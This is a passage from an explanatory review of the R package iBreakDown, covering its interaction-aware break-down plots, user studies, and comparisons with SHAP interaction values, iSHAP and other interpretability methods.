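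Leaving out the three suspicious data sets makes the benchmark more convincing. The share of explanations with a pair falls to 4.4% at depth 1, but stays at 33.1% for depth 2, 47.6% for depth 3 and 51.3% for the random forests. The method finds far more interactions in models that can represent them, as Gosiewska and Biecek argue.

Users of the package have to choose a scale too. In the manual, Biecek and colleagues run the uncertainty check on a logistic regression without interaction terms, with a comment that additive models have no explanation-level uncertainty. Logistic regression is additive in log-odds, but `explain()` uses its probabilities by default, so the contributions do vary with the order. To explain log-odds instead, the user can supply a different prediction function:

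```r
logit <- glm(survived == "yes" ~ gender + age + fare,
             data = people, family = "binomial")

ex_logit <- explain(logit, data = people[, vars],
                    predict_function = function(m, d)
                      predict(m, d, type = "link"))
```

The better scale depends on the purpose. For a doctor who wants to know a patient's risk, the interaction of 0.28 is real, because the two risk factors together raise the probability by far more than the sum of their separate effects. Log-odds are better for checking whether the model has learned a special rule for the combination, since a model without such a rule has a score of zero on that scale. But log-odds are difficult to use with random forests, which average their trees' outputs directly as probabilities. When all the trees agree, the probability can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

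## Reception, use and the alternatives

"Do Not Trust Additive Explanations" appears to have stayed a preprint. The May 2020 version is headed "preprint", and the package's CRAN page still pointed to the preprint in 2026.

The paper's argument has received little independent discussion. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, cite it when noting that LIME and Shapley values do not separate main effects from interactions. iBreakDown does not separate them either, and it is not among the remedies listed there. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, cite the paper when warning that additive explanations can mislead. They propose a rather similar method and compare it with SHAP and LIME, but not with iBreakDown. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*,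 reviews methods for measuring interactions but does not mention iBreakDown.

### Use in other software

Most people who install iBreakDown probably get it through another package. iBreakDown's CRAN page lists four packages that import it: DALEX, modelStudio (which builds interactive dashboards), arenar and EIX. R-universe, a site that builds and distributes R packages, showed about 4,500 downloads of iBreakDown a month in late 2026. That figure is a poor guide to how many people look at plots with interactions, because every new installation of DALEX can add to it and `break_down()` leaves interactions off by default.

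The group also teaches the method in its textbook, *Explanatory Model Analysis*, by Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski. The chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* calls the method's explanations "more correct" than additive ones when a model has interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek mention a separate Python library, piBreakDown. The Python edition of DALEX also offers the method as the explanation type `break_down_interactions`.

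Version 2.1.2, released in December 2023, was still current in November 2026, when it passed all nine automatic checks on R-universe. Development has largely stopped. Ecosyste.ms recorded no new issues or pull requests in the year to about August 2025, so users can't count on a fix for the fault with multiclass models. Interactive plots need the package r2d3, which R does not install automatically with iBreakDown. The missing package probably caused a `plotD3()` error in CRAN's *check results iBreakDown* from December 2025.

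### Whether people understand the plots

Gosiewska and Biecek warn that explanations with interactions may be harder to understand than additive ones, and they call for extensive cognitive studies. The group has since run a user study, but it tested only the additive plots. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, asked 30 people, most of them students, which of a random forest's predictions for 12 hospital patients with COVID-19 were right. The model had predicted whether each patient would develop acute kidney injury, and it was wrong about six of them.

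With a break-down plot alone, 52.2% of the answers were correct, barely better than guessing. Baniecki and colleagues then added a curve that showed how the prediction would change with the most important variable, and accuracy rose to 63.6%. Adding Shapley values and a second curve raised it to 65.8%. The first figure slightly understates how well participants did with the plot because "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer. Without those answers, accuracy was about 60% with the plot alone and 69% with all the explanations. Some of the gain may also come from the extra time participants had, since they all saw the explanations in the same order and there was no control group.

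The task was difficult for any plot of this kind, because a break-down plot shows how the model reached its prediction, and that may not show whether the prediction is right.

Two other user studies suggest that Gosiewska and Biecek's concern was justified. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, explanations that included non-additive effects tended to be more accurate, but machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive ones. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users need from explanations, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting variables. Participants wanted to choose the pairs of variables themselves, and the study suggests that software should highlight the important pairs.

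iBreakDown does pick out pairs, and its joint bar looks much simpler than a heatmap. But a bar that looks like all the others may also lead readers to take the 8-year-old's +0.039 for the size of the interaction alone. Nobody appears to have tested how people read these bars.

### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values suit someone who wants to see an interaction separately from the main effects. With A(S) again the average prediction once the variables in S are fixed, the interaction of variables i and j after S is

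I(S) = A(S ∪ {i, j}) − A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S ∪ {j}) + A(S).

iBreakDown ranks pairs by I(∅), the interaction measured from the baseline. The SHAP method treats the pair as one unit, considers every order of that unit and the other variables, and averages I(S) over those orders. It then takes half of each interaction out of the Shapley values of the two variables, which leaves their main effects. For the second-class boy in the Titanic table, the methods give these results in percentage points:

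| Method | Second class | Being a boy | Joint term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +22.0 | +49.2 | | +71.2 |
| iBreakDown | | | +71.2 | +71.2 |
| SHAP interaction values | −7.0 | +20.2 | +58.0 | +71.2 |

The last row is the most informative. It shows that second class lowered survival among males in general, that being a boy raised it, and that the combination added far more than either. (The software usually splits the 58.0 into two entries of 29.0.)

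Gosiewska and Biecek object that averaging over orders makes it hard to judge how stable an explanation is. For example, if only age, fare and class are considered for the 8-year-old in first class, and the other variables are left unfixed, the interaction between fare and class is −0.231 before age is fixed and −0.026 after. The SHAP interaction value averages these to about −0.13. A reader who sees only that average can't tell that the interaction nearly vanishes once age is fixed at eight.

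However, iBreakDown's plot does not show this either, since each bar comes from one path. An analyst could also record the spread of I(S) over random orders, as Gosiewska and Biecek do for single variables. Their objection is a good reason to report that spread, but not a reason to prefer iBreakDown.

The computation needed for SHAP interaction values depends on the model. Oh notes that they can be computed exactly for tree ensembles, which include random forests and gradient boosting, and that they are usually the better choice for those models. For other models, the exact calculation needs an average for every set of variables. With 20 variables, that is 1,048,576 averages, compared with at most 231 for iBreakDown, so in practice SHAP software has to sample.

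### Larger groups and shapiq

SHAP interaction values stop at pairs, so they spread a three-way interaction, like the one between age, fare and class, over smaller terms. Newer indices, such as Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and k-SII, let the user choose the maximum size of a group that gets its own value. The software library shapiq computes them for any model, with approximations where necessary and an exact algorithm for tree ensembles. Hubert Baniecki worked on both iBreakDown and shapiq, according to his publication list, *Lista publikacji*.

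These indices are useful for checking whether pairs are enough, but they produce many terms. Ten variables give 55 terms for single variables and pairs, 175 with triples added, and 1,023 for all groups. Xu and colleagues applied n-Shapley values, which can cover every group, to a prediction of bicycle rentals and got 751 non-zero terms. For a COVID-19 patient, the same method took 30 minutes on a laptop and produced 2,516 terms, some of them hard to reconcile.

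Xu and colleagues' own method, iSHAP, is the closest alternative to iBreakDown. It too puts each variable into exactly one group and gives each group one bar, but it chooses and measures the groups differently:

1. For every pair, it samples sets S and uses a t-test to check whether the average interaction differs from zero.
2. It considers only groups whose variables are linked by pairs that pass the test.
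3. It looks for the grouping whose separate contributions add up most closely to the prediction, with a penalty for every pair of variables inside a group.
4. It calculates Shapley values with the groups as players, which averages over all orders of the groups.

iSHAP therefore has no single path, has a test for noise, and allows groups of three or more. The t-test can still miss an interaction that is positive after some sets and negative after others. An exact search handles up to 32 variables within an hour, and a faster approximate search handles hundreds.

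The COVID-19 patient shows the benefit of a larger group. He was a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes, and the model correctly predicted that he would survive. SHAP attributed +7.1 percentage points towards survival to hypertension, a known risk factor. iSHAP put age, hypertension and diabetes in one group, which iBreakDown could not have shown as a single bar. Xu and colleagues explain that both diseases lower predicted survival on average, but much less for a man of 55 than for the older patients who dominate the data.

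iSHAP looks like the better design for someone who wants interactions in a simple chart. iBreakDown is easier to obtain and runs inside DALEX. Without a direct comparison, nobody knows how often their explanations would differ.

### Describing how a variable acts

A number for an interaction does not reveal what kind of interaction it is. Oh gives the example of two yes-or-no variables. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common:

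| Model and case | Baseline | First fixed | Second fixed | Both fixed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Either is yes"; both are yes | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| "Both are yes"; only the first is yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the first case, each variable makes the other unnecessary. In the second, the missing condition removes the effect of the first variable. The interaction is −0.25 in both cases.

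Oh's method compares a variable's effect when it is fixed first with its effect when it is fixed last, and also takes into account the effect of the other variables without it. It gives the variable one of six labels: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. For the second-class boy, class contributes −7.0 points when fixed first and +51.0 when fixed last, so its label would be "reversed". Age goes from +20.2 to +78.2, so its label would be "amplified". These labels describe the Titanic example better than a joint bar of +71.2.

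The first stage takes little computation because the amount grows in proportion to the number of variables. Identifying which variables interact requires a second stage, where Oh's method was slightly less accurate than dedicated indices. iBreakDown users can get the two main numbers for a variable by running the additive version twice, with that variable first and then last in `order`.

### Models that need less explanation

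An analyst who has not yet chosen a model can instead follow Molnar and colleagues, who recommend starting with linear models and decision trees, then trying generalized additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each variable. The analyst can also add terms for particular pairs of variables, so all interactions in such a model are explicit and nobody has to infer them from average predictions.

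Choosing a simpler model instead requires fitting and comparing several models, and may lose some accuracy. Molnar and colleagues cite a review in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and medical studies in which logistic regression did as well as more complex methods. They would accept a complex model only if its advantage is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This rule is sensible for decisions about loans or medical care, where a wrong explanation can do harm. iBreakDown is for cases where the complex model is clearly better, or where someone else has already chosen it.

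Even a linear model becomes hard to interpret when it has many variables and interactions, and a logistic model without interaction terms can still have interactions on the probability scale.

### Later evidence on additive explanations

Xu and colleagues tested whether additive explanations are less faithful to a model, which Gosiewska and Biecek had argued but not tested. They took two cases and built a third by choosing each variable's value at random from one or the other. They predicted the model's output for the new case by adding up contributions from the explanations of the first two. With linear models, all the methods were almost perfect. On a credit data set, SHAP and LIME reached an R² of only 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, while iSHAP reached 0.9.

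This supports the claim that additive explanations are unfaithful, though iSHAP's inventors designed and ran the test. Leaving out interactions does not fully explain the result, since n-Shapley values, which include them, also scored only 0.6 to 0.7.

Oh's results support the same conclusion. On real data, 45–57% of pairs of variables with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels, so nearly equal values often represented different behaviour. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* supports the charge of inconsistency because it found that explanation methods treat the non-additive parts of a model differently.

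*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, cannot represent the linear or additive models that common explanation methods use as stand-ins. This is a stronger claim than Gosiewska and Biecek made. They wrote only that complex models are usually non-additive, and they considered only tabular data. As a remedy, the paper proposes a new stand-in model designed for transformers, whereas iBreakDown uses joint bars for pairs of variables.

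Molnar and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to iBreakDown as much as to SHAP. When variables are related, both methods rely on predictions for unrealistic cases, like the deck crew with expensive tickets. The problem is worse if the model relies on interactions. Fixing two variables together does not solve it, because the other values in each row stay as they were.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) avoids artificial cases by averaging predictions over real ones. The tool draws a curve for one variable, such as bicycle rentals by hour, then redraws it for cases similar to the one being explained, first on weekends and then on winter weekends. Each subset contains at least 50 cases. The curves show the shape of an interaction, which a bar cannot do, and can include more than two variables. But winter weekends may also differ from other days in ways the user has not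 selected, such as the weather, and those differences also affect the curve.
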